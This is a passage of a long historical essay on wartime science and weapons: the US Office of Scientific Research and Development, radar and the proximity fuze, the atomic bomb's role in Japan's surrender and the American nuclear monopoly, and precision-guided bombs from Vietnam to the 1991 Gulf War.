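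On 12 June 1940, as France was collapsing, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Franklin Roosevelt a one-page proposal for civilian scientists to develop weapons under their own management. Roosevelt agreed immediately. A year later, the committee they had created became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, by the economists Gross and Sampat (2022), describes how the OSRD worked.

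The agency was small, with 850 full-time employees and about 1,500 people in all at its peak. It paid universities and firms to do the research, through more than 2,500 contracts worth $536 million. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) gives an earlier count by the same economists of just over 2,200. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in 1942–43. Ten universities received 61.5% of the money, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23%. The ten largest industrial contractors received 12.5%.

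Most worthwhile projects, Bush later wrote, began in OSRD's specialist sections, where civilian scientists met officers who knew the problem in the field. The section wrote a plan, a committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. Contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. The contract specified a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. It typically ran for about six months, and OSRD extended it if the work was going well. OSRD also paid overheads, which was new. Several companies refused an early version of the contract that let the government decide who would own their inventions, so OSRD usually let firms take out the patents and kept a free licence for military use.

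The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) put speed ahead of cost, so when nobody knew which approach would work, it often paid for several. In May 1942 it was backing five ways of making the material for an atomic bomb, before the army took the work over as the Manhattan Project. OSRD's malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds on animals and 80 on people. The best new drug, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Troops instead took atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war. They took it after trials showed it was safe and General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered its use.

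Bush could go directly to Roosevelt, and he chaired a committee that advised the American chiefs of staff on new weapons. Army and navy liaison officers followed individual projects. OSRD also began sending scientists to the front, because soldiers testing a new device without help often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. Relations with the military were not always good, as the Naval Research Laboratory saw OSRD as a competitor and the services kept replacing their liaison officers. Gross and Sampat warn that much of the evidence comes from people who ran the agency and had their own plans for science policy after the war.

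### The cavity magnetron

A radar antenna of width *D*, working at wavelength λ, produces a beam roughly λ/*D* radians wide. A beam of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, needs an antenna 15 metres wide at a wavelength of 1.5 metres, but only 1 metre wide at 10 centimetres, which is small enough to fit in the nose of an aircraft. British, German and American engineers understood this before 1940, but nobody could generate enough power at such short wavelengths. The best American device produced about one watt at 10 centimetres.

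In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built a microwave generator that produced hundreds of times as much power as earlier ones and soon reached several kilowatts. Their cavity magnetron was a copper block with a hole through the middle and smaller cavities around it, each open to the centre through a slot. A heated rod in the middle gives off electrons, and a high voltage pulls them outwards. A magnet bends their paths so that they sweep past the slots, which makes the cavities resonate at a wavelength set by their size, much as blowing across a bottle makes it hum.

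Britain had few factories or laboratories to spare for the magnetron. In September 1940 Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the government, led a mission to the United States and offered it Britain's military secrets, hoping for American research and production in return. The mission brought a magnetron with it. Bell Telephone Laboratories found that it produced about 15 kilowatts, and an X-ray showed that it had eight cavities, although the British drawings had six. The makers had tried different numbers of cavities and not updated the drawings. Bell copied the sample, so American magnetrons had eight.

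Bush's committee then created the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, choosing the name to suggest nuclear physics. By mid-December it had about 30 physicists, few of whom had worked on radar before. On 4 January 1941 their first radar set picked up the Boston skyline from a rooftop. By August 1945 the laboratory had 3,897 employees and had worked on more than 100 radar systems.

One of these systems was a gun-laying radar that could follow an aircraft automatically. The staff demonstrated the method on 31 May 1941. The army tested a prototype on a truck the following February, found that it measured range to within about 20 yards, and ordered 1,256 sets in April 1942. The radar first reached combat in early 1944, almost three years after the demonstration, and that summer it directed guns against the V-1.

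Manufacturing caused much of the delay. The laboratory had expected to hand over a working model for companies to copy, but exact copies often failed to perform like the original. Companies therefore sent engineers to the laboratory to learn the technique, and its researchers went to the factories with their designs. One maker of car locks learned to make waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves. The laboratory built urgently needed sets by hand. General Electric had an order for 100 long-range warning radars but could not deliver any before 1945, so the laboratory made five, the only ones available during the war.

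### The proximity fuze

An anti-aircraft shell rarely hits an aircraft, so it has to burst nearby. With a time fuze, gunners predicted how long the shell would take to reach the target and set a clock in its nose before firing. Early Radio History gives the effective burst range of a 5-inch naval shell as about 70 yards. A shell moving at 500 metres a second covers that distance in 0.13 seconds, so a small error in the setting wasted it. Ships compensated by firing large numbers of shells.

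A proximity fuze contains a tiny radio transmitter and uses the body of the shell as its antenna. An aircraft reflects some of the signal. Because the shell and the aircraft are moving relative to each other, the reflection returns at a slightly different frequency. If they are approaching at speed *v*, the difference is

*f* = 2*v*/λ.

At a wavelength of 1.5 metres and a closing speed of 500 metres a second, the outgoing and returning signals differ in frequency by about 670 hertz. They combine in the fuze's circuit and make its current rise and fall at that rate. The reflection gets stronger as the shell nears the target, and once the fluctuation is large enough, it triggers a switch that detonates the shell.

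British researchers proposed the proximity fuze in 1939 and tried it in rockets in June 1940. Tizard's mission passed their circuits to the Americans, who wanted a fuze that would also work in shells. A rocket accelerates at about 100 times gravity, but a shell accelerates at up to 20,000 times gravity and spins nearly 30,000 times a minute. An American group under the physicist Merle Tuve spent most of its effort on making the fuze survive these forces. It adapted miniature valves (electron tubes) from hearing aids and packed the components in wax and oil. In January 1942 about half the test fuzes worked, and the navy accepted them anyway. In August a cruiser shot down three target drones with four shells. The fuze destroyed its first Japanese aircraft on 5 January 1943, when, according to Defense Media Network, the cruiser *Helena* fired two rounds at a dive bomber near Guadalcanal.

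American industry, with more than 2,000 suppliers taking part, made about 22 million fuzes for roughly $1 billion. The price per fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

The best evidence of the fuze's effect is the US Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945), which counts the 5-inch shells ships fired and the aircraft they shot down with them.

| | Ordinary shells per aircraft | Proximity-fuzed shells per aircraft | Ratio |
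|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 252 | none used | |
| 1943 | 592 | 150 | 4.0 |
| 1944 | 1,157 | 421 | 2.7 |
| 1945 | 627 | 366 | 1.7 |
| 1943–45 | 740 | 340 | 2.2 |

(The navy printed 508 and 155 for 1943, but these do not match its own totals of shells and aircraft.)

The fuze therefore roughly doubled the value of a shell over the war as a whole. Larger estimates are common: NavWeaps's is three to four times, which fits the figures for 1943, and Bush's was seven. Between October 1944 and January 1945, ships needed 310 proximity-fuzed shells or 1,162 ordinary ones to shoot down each suicide aircraft, according to figures that DiGiulian adapted from a book by John Campbell, though these cover only about 44 aircraft. The aircraft approached so fast that crews could hardly keep the time settings on ordinary shells up to date.

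The navy's ratios may understate the proximity fuze's advantage, because the carrier groups, which used a high proportion of the new fuzes, opened fire at 12,000 yards or more, where any shell was likely to miss. But the 40 mm and 20 mm guns, whose shells were too small for the fuze, accounted for 61% of the aircraft that ships destroyed, and proximity-fuzed shells for only 15%. If the ships had fired ordinary 5-inch shells instead, at the success rate those shells achieved each year, they would have shot down about 180 fewer aircraft out of roughly 2,250, or 8%.

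For most of the war the Allies used the proximity fuze only where an unexploded shell would fall into the sea or otherwise stay out of German hands. They feared that Germany would copy it, as they had feared with the metal strips that confused radar. The army's artillery in Europe did not get the fuze until December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes. Soldiers could have used it sooner, because shells that burst just above the ground were much deadlier to infantry in the open than shells that buried themselves first. German engineers worked on at least 30 designs of their own but never got one into service.

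### Why Germany got less from its scientists

Germany had some of the best physicists, chemists and engineers in the world, but it drove many of them out. A law of April 1933 removed Jewish and politically unwanted people from public employment, including the universities. Estimates of the share of physicists who lost their posts range from about one in seven to one in four. Some later worked for the Allies. Hans Bethe, whom the University of Tübingen had dismissed, worked for a time at the Radiation Laboratory, and Felix Bloch, who had left Leipzig, worked on radar jamming at Harvard.

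Germany divided control over its remaining scientists. *Reichsforschungsrat* (Colby and Goudsmit, 1945), written by two American physicists in March 1945, reports what Allied investigators had learned about the German research council of that name. The air force, army, navy and even the postal department had each assigned projects to universities separately. An earlier research council under the education minister had little power. In January 1943 a new one under Göring took over to coordinate everything, and it included an office for keeping scientists out of the army. Colby and Goudsmit did not know how far the services complied. Two months after the council's creation, the air ministry was already asking researchers to fill in its forms in a special way for air force projects, "for security reasons". The United States had created a central body two and a half years before Göring's council,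 when it was not yet at war.

The contrast with Germany can be overdrawn. Americans also fought over jurisdiction, and in spring 1944 the Massachusetts draft authorities demanded 50 men from the Radiation Laboratory, until Bush intervened. German military research was well funded long before 1943. The Max Planck Society's *The Second World War and science* describes the aerodynamic testing facility at Göttingen, which had wind tunnels for aircraft and water tunnels for torpedoes, as an early case of Big Science. In *„Wehrhaftmachung“ und „Kriegswichtigkeit“*, the historian Helmut Maier argues that Nazi science officials, whom others often call incompetent, knew early on how to put a metals institute in Stuttgart to military use.

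Germany also led in several fields, including ballistic missiles, guided bombs, fast submarines and high-speed aerodynamics. Its most alarming lead was in nerve gas. By 1945 it had made about 12,000 tons of tabun. The Allies had no equivalent and did not know tabun existed. Germany never used it, partly because Hitler's advisers wrongly believed the Allies had nerve gas too.

German scientists kept inventing things despite poor coordination. It probably did more harm to work that involved several services, such as radar, where the air force, the navy and industry all needed the same scarce people and parts. Germany had given up most of its research on centimetre wavelengths by the time the Allies began to use them.

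### Research against mass production

The quantity of weapons, as well as invention, helps explain the Allied victory. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 aircraft, the Soviet Union 40,000 and Britain 26,000. Germany built about 40,000 and Japan 28,000, so the Allies had an advantage of 2.4 to 1. In anti-aircraft fire, the proximity fuze doubled the effect of some shells, but the total weight of shells the US Navy could fire grew elevenfold. The chapter *Bureau of Ordnance* records a report by James Forrestal, the US Navy Secretary, that the navy's guns could fire 411 tons of shells in 15 seconds in mid-1940 and 4,500 tons five years later.

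The Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land. Between three-quarters and four-fifths of German combat deaths are usually attributed to the war against it, and about 8.7 million Soviet soldiers died by the official count, compared with some 400,000 Americans. The Red Army fought mainly with familiar types of tanks, artillery and aircraft. It received hundreds of thousands of American lorries but very little of what OSRD had developed.

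Richard Overy argues in *Why the Allies Won* (1995) that larger resources did not guarantee victory, because the Allies still had to turn them into effective forces. He emphasises how much those forces improved after 1941, especially the Red Army. Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that the famous land battles destroyed only a small part of what Germany and Japan produced, and that Allied air and sea power did much more damage by stopping weapons from being built or from reaching the front.

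Allied research looks more important if O'Brien is right that air and sea power decided the war. Nearly half the money in OSRD's main budget for weapons research after 1942 went to radar, jamming, anti-submarine work and the proximity fuze, which mattered mostly in the air and at sea. But O'Brien's argument relies on counting equipment, which is only part of an army's strength. By 1944 Germany could replace tanks more easily than trained soldiers, and most of its losses of trained soldiers had been in the east.

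David Edgerton questions the attention that historians give to new inventions. *The Shock of the Old* (2006) argues that an invention's importance depends on how much better it was than the available alternatives, and that people tend to credit it with everything they used it for. His *Britain's War Machine* (2011) describes Britain as a rich country with plenty of experts in government, which had long planned to fight with machines. On this view, the magnetron should be judged against a war fought with the longer-wave radar that Britain already had, and its contribution is smaller by that comparison.

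The dates also count against a decisive role for OSRD. It had spent only about 35% of its eventual total by the middle of 1943. By then the Germans had lost at Stalingrad and in Tunisia, and Dönitz had withdrawn his U-boats from the main Atlantic convoy routes. Centimetric radar had helped to defeat the U-boats, but much of that equipment was British. If the United States had left research to the armed services and industry, Germany would very probably still have lost. The war would have lasted longer and killed more Allied soldiers and sailors, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. (The atomic bomb is a separate question, because Germany surrendered before it was ready.)

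### What the laboratories depended on

Research was a small part of the cost of the new devices. OSRD's radar contracts came to $157 million, equal to about 5% of the more than $3.3 billion that the American armed forces spent on radar and jamming equipment. For the proximity fuze, OSRD authorised $26 million, equal to about 3% of the roughly $1 billion spent on production. The services and companies also paid for some research, so its true share was higher, but most of the money clearly went into manufacturing.

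Penicillin depended on factories in the same way. British scientists had purified it and shown its promise, but could not produce enough for proper trials. OSRD backed attempts to synthesise it, which failed. Meanwhile, about 20 companies learned to grow the mould on a huge scale with help from another agency, the War Production Board. By June 1945 they were making nearly 650 billion units a month, enough for some 650,000 patients.

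The armed forces also had to know what to do with a new device. On the morning of 7 December 1941, an American army radar in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft more than 130 miles out, on their way to Pearl Harbor. The operators reported it, but the officer on duty assumed they had seen American bombers due that morning. The radar had worked, but Hawaii had no functioning equivalent of Dowding's filter room.

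In February 1943 Germany recovered a magnetron from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam, and its engineers soon understood and reproduced it. By about October U-boats had a receiver that could warn them of centimetric radar, some seven months after Allied aircraft had begun to use it widely against them. A German centimetric radar for night fighters reached only a few aircraft, in the last weeks of the war. It took longer than the fairly simple receiver because it needed components, test equipment and skilled engineers that German industry could no longer spare.

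## The atomic bomb and the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb has a better claim than any other weapon to have ended a war by itself. An American aircraft dropped the first one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and Japan announced its surrender nine days later. For the next four years only the United States had atomic bombs, and nobody had a good defence against them. But Japan was close to defeat before Hiroshima, and the American monopoly brought no comparable victory over the Soviet Union.

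### The Manhattan Project

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a large enough piece of metal, this chain reaction grows until it blows the metal apart, in about a millionth of a second. Physicists in several countries understood the principle by 1940, but obtaining the metal was much harder. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is hard to separate because it is chemically almost identical to the rest, and plutonium has to come from a reactor, which nobody had yet built.

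The US Army's effort to produce both metals, the Manhattan Project, officially began on 18 June 1942, according to the National Park Service, and employed 125,310 people at its peak two years later. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates from a once-secret personnel report that about half a million people passed through it before the end of the war, because so many workers quit or lost their jobs. The project cost about $2 billion, slightly under 1% of American spending on the war. More than half of this went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where three plants separated uranium at a cost of $1.19 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, employed a couple of thousand people at most. It tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945,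 three weeks before Hiroshima.

Germany had started earlier than the United States. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the German army had a research programme within a year. Early in 1942 the army decided that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the work. Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled his surprise at how little money the physicists requested in June 1942. By a common estimate, Germany spent about a thousandth as much as the United States. After a misleading test, its physicists had ruled out graphite as a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. They depended instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which saboteurs and bombers put out of action in 1943. The German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

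Two refugees from Nazi rule, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Britain that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Their figure was too low, but it persuaded the British, and through them the Americans, that a bomb could be built during the war. Some German physicists later hinted that they had deliberately held back from building one. Secret British recordings of them in captivity make this doubtful, because their leader, Werner Heisenberg, at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima.

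### Japan in August 1945

By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy and nearly all its merchant shipping. *The Winning Weapon?* (Wilson, 2007) reports that American bombers had attacked 66 cities besides Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that more than 8 million people were homeless. The United States would have won without the atomic bomb, so it was not decisive in the sense used here. In the words of the German commentator Josef Joffe, the bomb "confirmed rather than caused" Japan's defeat. Historians disagree about whether it made Japan surrender sooner.

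Japan's leaders knew they were losing and had two plans for getting better terms. One was to have the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, mediate a peace. The other, called Ketsu Go, was to fight a final battle on the southern island of Kyushu and kill so many Americans that the United States would compromise. The decision lay with the six men of the Supreme War Council, who all had to agree, and with Emperor Hirohito, who very rarely overruled anyone.

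| August 1945 | Events |
|---|---|
| 6 | The United States bombs Hiroshima. |
| 7 | The cabinet sends investigators. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo presses Moscow for an answer on mediation. |
| 8 | Hirohito tells Togo that the war must end. That evening in Moscow, the Soviet Union declares war. |
| 9 | Soviet armies invade Manchuria. The Council meets, hears during the meeting that the United States has bombed Nagasaki, and splits three to three over terms. |
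| 10 | Soon after midnight, Hirohito backs surrender on one condition, that the monarchy survives. |
| 12 | The American reply arrives, placing the emperor under the occupation commander. |
| 14 | Hirohito intervenes again and accepts it. |
| 15 | A coup attempt fails, and Japanese radio broadcasts Hirohito's announcement. |

The two bombs had killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year.

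The Japanese historian Sadao Asada argues that only the emperor's decision made the military leaders accept surrender. In the exchange *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, Asada writes that "what moved the emperor was the shock of the atomic bomb". Hirohito's words to Togo on 8 August support this, because he spoke them before the Soviet attack. The bomb also undermined the plan for a final battle. That December, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki said that the Council had been counting on an American landing, and that with such a weapon the Americans no longer needed to land.

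Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2007), a historian of Russia, thinks Soviet entry into the war mattered more than the atomic bombs. In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, he points out that Hiroshima did not change Japanese policy. Togo was still waiting for Moscow, and Hasegawa reads Hirohito's words of 8 August as a wish to speed up the mediation. The Soviet attack ended any hope of mediation and meant Japan would have to fight the final battle against two enemies. It also gave the Japanese a reason to surrender quickly. On 13 August Suzuki warned that if Japan delayed, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, as well as Manchuria and Korea. Hasegawa thinks Soviet entry alone would almost certainly have produced a surrender before 1 November, the planned date of the American invasion, and the two bombs alone probably would not have.

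Both sides rely on some weak evidence. Hasegawa stresses that the Council did not meet until after the Soviet attack, but Suzuki's staff had already been arranging a meeting for that morning. Asada relies partly on Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, who had an obvious interest in portraying Hirohito as a peacemaker. Wilson adds that it was less embarrassing for Japan's leaders to have lost to a scientific miracle than through their own mistakes.

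Wilson goes further and suggests that the bombs may have had no effect, since Hiroshima was not very different from other raids that summer. He estimates that a typical raid of 500 bombers delivered 4 to 5 kilotons of bombs, compared with 16 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. But at the 8,000 to 10,000 pounds he gives for each bomber, the total is only 2 to 2.5 kilotons, which makes the atomic bomb six to eight times as powerful as a typical raid. His better evidence is that the Americans bombed 25 other cities in the three weeks before Hiroshima, and by his count eight of them suffered greater damage, though none lost as many people. Still, the comparison leaves out Suzuki's observation that the Americans might now be able to win without landing.

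In the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*, the American historian Richard Frank combines the two explanations, arguing that someone with authority had to decide to surrender and the armed forces then had to obey. He attributes the decision mainly to the bomb and says Soviet entry helped get the forces to comply. Commanders in China and Southeast Asia, with between a quarter and a third of all Japanese servicemen, at first refused to surrender. They faced a threat from the Soviet army but not from atomic bombs. Hirohito's broadcast to the public mentioned the bomb and not the Soviet Union, while his message to the forces two days later did the reverse.

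Frank's account seems the most convincing, but neither message proves what Hirohito himself thought, because a ruler chooses his words to suit his audience. The two shocks came less than three days apart, and Torashiro Kawabe, the deputy chief of the army staff, said in 1949 that he could not tell which had counted for more. A 1946 American survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered before November without either, but the historian Barton Bernstein has shown that the survey's own evidence does not support this. The bombs probably shortened the war by a few weeks to several months.

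### A very small arsenal

After the war the United States had far fewer atomic bombs than most people assumed. The table compares the official count in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Official count | Higher estimate | Total yield, official (megatons) |
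|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The early arsenal was weaker than even these numbers suggest, because it consisted largely of unassembled parts. A team of about 40 needed two days to assemble one bomb, and there were too few teams. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. When President Harry Truman learned in 1947 how few there were, someone in the room thought he "looked grim and gray". The number was kept highly secret. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law on atomic energy, complained that the public could not tell whether the country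 had five bombs or five hundred.

The monopoly brought few diplomatic gains. At a London conference in September 1945, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov jokingly asked his American counterpart whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded almost nothing. A year later Joseph Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

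In June 1948 Stalin closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. It let newspapers infer that these aircraft could carry atomic bombs, but none of them could. American and British transports then flew about 2.3 million tons of supplies into the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American bomb had not stopped him from starting the blockade, but fear of it may have discouraged him from shooting at the transports, though he had other good reasons to avoid a war.

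### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft detected the fallout over the Pacific a few days later. The Central Intelligence Agency had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most likely one at mid-1953, and repeated this forecast in a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had said it could take up to 20 years, largely because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. Soviet troops found a useful supply of uranium in Germany, and mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia soon provided more.

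Vannevar Bush and his deputy James Conant had made a much better forecast in September 1944, when they told the secretary of war that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. They argued from general principles because they knew very little about Soviet work.

Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and a young American physicist, Theodore Hall, independently supplied some of the same information. Most estimates are that this saved the Soviet project between one and two years. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki, because Stalin's officials wanted the first attempt to work. Soviet physicists already had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951. The Soviet Union still had to produce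 its own plutonium, and Wellerstein cites estimates that its project employed about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American one had needed by August 1945.

If the American advantage began at Hiroshima, it lasted almost 49 months, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Germany took 34 months to match *Dreadnought*. But if the advantage required the 400 bombs that planners wanted, the United States did not reach that number until 1951, after the Soviet test. The lack of a defence against the bomb did little to prolong the monopoly, because the Soviet Union could copy the weapon.

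### The case for striking first

Several prominent people thought the United States should use its monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Russell later denied saying this, then admitted it. Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, called in October 1948 for a settlement with Moscow while only the West had the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack.

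They reasoned that the Soviet Union was exhausted after losing about 27 million people, that it would certainly get the bomb, and that a later war between two nuclear powers would be far worse. Opponents could answer that there were too few bombs, but this was partly America's own choice. The wartime schedule had called for seven bombs by 1 November 1945. The United States built only seven in the whole of 1946 and four in 1947, while workers left and Congress argued over who should control the programme. Even two a month would have given it more than 50 by the end of 1947, instead of 13. (Production was not entirely a matter of will, since the reactors that made the plutonium were also having technical trouble.)

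Even with more bombs, the air force would have struggled to deliver them. In 1948 it had only about 30 aircraft able to carry an atomic bomb. When its new bomber commander, Curtis LeMay, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, not one crew completed the mission as planned, and the average miss was about two miles. The Hiroshima bomb had destroyed most buildings within about one mile. American maps of Soviet cities were also poor, and some dated from before the war.

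In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. If every bomber got through, they expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But they did not think it would force the Soviet Union to surrender or would keep the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet armed forces had nearly 3 million men, about twice as many as the American forces, so America's allies would have suffered the consequences of the attack. The United States would probably have had to occupy the Soviet Union to keep it from rebuilding its weapons plants.

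Truman did not want such a war. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that he was deeply hostile to nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, despite his reputation for defending their use. He kept the bombs under civilian control during the Berlin crisis, when the military asked for them. But he also hoped they would frighten people. In an extract from the book published by CrimeReads, Truman hears about the successful tests of spring 1948 and says that if Stalin could see one, "there wouldn't be any question about another war".

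Advocates of a first strike were probably right that the United States could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union at little risk to its own cities. It is much less likely that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union, at least before 1949. A first strike might have had a better chance a few years after the monopoly ended. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many, and neither yet had the missile submarines that now protect a country's ability to retaliate. In April 1950 NSC 68, a policy paper written for Truman, rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it might not work. Some officials still wanted to attack. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech suggesting that the United States start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and Truman's government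 disowned it.

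## Precision-guided weapons from Vietnam to Ukraine

Precision-guided weapons are bombs, shells and missiles that correct their course on the way to the target. Because they miss by only a few metres, they need far less explosive than an atomic bomb, which can miss by half a mile and still destroy its target. Germany sank a battleship with a guided bomb, the Fritz X, in 1943, but guided bombs became important in American bombing only towards the end of the Vietnam War. The United States has since used precision-guided weapons to win some victories with few losses, but it has also lost two long wars.

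### How guidance works

To guide a bomb by laser, an aircraft or a soldier on the ground points a laser at the target. A detector in the bomb's nose has four segments. If more of the reflected light falls on one segment than on the others, the fins turn the bomb until the light is even. This works against anything the crew can see, including a moving vehicle. But cloud, smoke or dust can block the beam, and somebody has to keep it on the target until the bomb lands.

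Inertial guidance needs no outside signal. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure every change in the weapon's motion, and a computer adds these up to work out how far it has travelled from its starting point. Errors add up too, so if the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant *a*, the position is wrong by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. With *a* = 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the weapon is 18 metres off after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten.

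A satellite-guided weapon times radio signals from at least four satellites, usually from the American Global Positioning System (GPS), and calculates its position to within a few metres. It works in any weather, and nobody has to watch the target. But it flies to a set of coordinates, so it misses a target that has moved and hits the wrong building if someone supplies the wrong coordinates. Most such weapons also have an inertial system, which takes over if the signal fails.

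Air forces measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aiming point that contains half the bombs. If misses follow a normal distribution, equally wide in every direction, a bomb lands more than a distance *R* from the aiming point with probability 2^(−(*R*/CEP)²). For a 90% chance that at least one of *n* bombs lands within *R*, an air force needs

*n* = 3.32 × (CEP ÷ *R*)².

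Suppose a bomb has to land within 10 metres of the foot of a bridge. With a CEP of 90 metres, *n* is about 270. With a CEP of 10 metres, it is 3.32, so four bombs are enough. Because the ratio is squared, halving the CEP cuts the number of bombs needed to a quarter.

The difference in a real war was smaller, though still large. CNA, the US Navy's research centre, calculated that 60% of laser-guided bombs aimed at bridges in the 1991 Gulf War hit them, against fewer than one in 14 unguided bombs. A 90% chance of at least one hit therefore took three guided bombs or at least 32 unguided ones. (One hit does not always bring down a bridge.)

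### The Thanh Hoa bridge

The Thanh Hoa bridge stood about 70 miles south of Hanoi, on a supply route to the war in South Vietnam. An attack by 79 American aircraft on 3 April 1965 failed to destroy it, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Attempts To Destroy The Thanh Hoa Bridge*. The US Air Force's Air University counts 873 unsuccessful sorties and at least 11 lost aircraft. Coonts and Tillman's *First Laser Bombs Bust the Dragon's Jaw* puts the losses at a dozen.

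John Vogt, a general who helped plan the bombing, put the typical CEP in combat (the radius within which half the bombs land) at 250 to 350 feet, or roughly 75 to 105 metres. In an interview that Hollway quotes, Vogt says that destroying such bridges for certain with ordinary bombs would have taken more sorties than all the air forces in Southeast Asia could fly. The Aviationist (2018) describes another Air Force attempt, in which transport aircraft dropped several pancake-shaped bombs, each weighing two and a half tons, into the river to float down and explode under the bridge. The bridge survived, and one of the transports was lost.

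Accounts differ on when guided bombs first succeeded against North Vietnam's Thanh Hoa Bridge. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *27 Apr 1972* credits the success to an attack on that date by 12 Phantom fighters, eight of them carrying laser-guided bombs. In the more usual version, cloud kept the crews from using their lasers that day, and television-guided bombs only damaged the bridge. On 13 May, 14 Phantoms knocked its western end off the abutment. The North Vietnamese began repairs, and American aircraft kept attacking the bridge until October.

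Guided bombs also helped stop North Vietnam's offensive that year. But the North Vietnamese had spent seven years learning to move supplies by ferry, ford and floating bridge, and the United States was already withdrawing its troops. It left the war in 1973, and North Vietnam won two years later.

### The air campaign of 1991

In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States attacked the Iraqi forces that had occupied Kuwait. It bombed for 43 days and launched a ground offensive only in the last 100 hours. Most of the bombs were unguided, although television repeatedly showed bombs hitting the exact centre of a building. *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, found that guided weapons made up only 8% of the tonnage but 84% of the cost of munitions. A ton of guided weapons therefore cost about 60 times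 as much as a ton of unguided ones. This comparison makes guided weapons look worse than they were, because it leaves out the cost of aircraft and crews, which had to make fewer trips when they used them.

The first large official study was the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by the historian Eliot Cohen. It called the war "one of the most operationally successful wars in history" and said air operations had played a preeminent role. Cohen was careful about what this meant for the future, and the survey's summary ends with the line "if a revolution is to occur, someone must make it" (quoted in Bloomgarden and Conetta).

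The auditors were more critical. They compared records of what aircraft had dropped with intelligence reports on the damage, and found that the Coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed, although the makers had promised one bomb per target. A second version of their report, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), put the F-117 stealth bomber's hit rate at 41 to 60%, below the 80% that the Pentagon and the manufacturer had reported.

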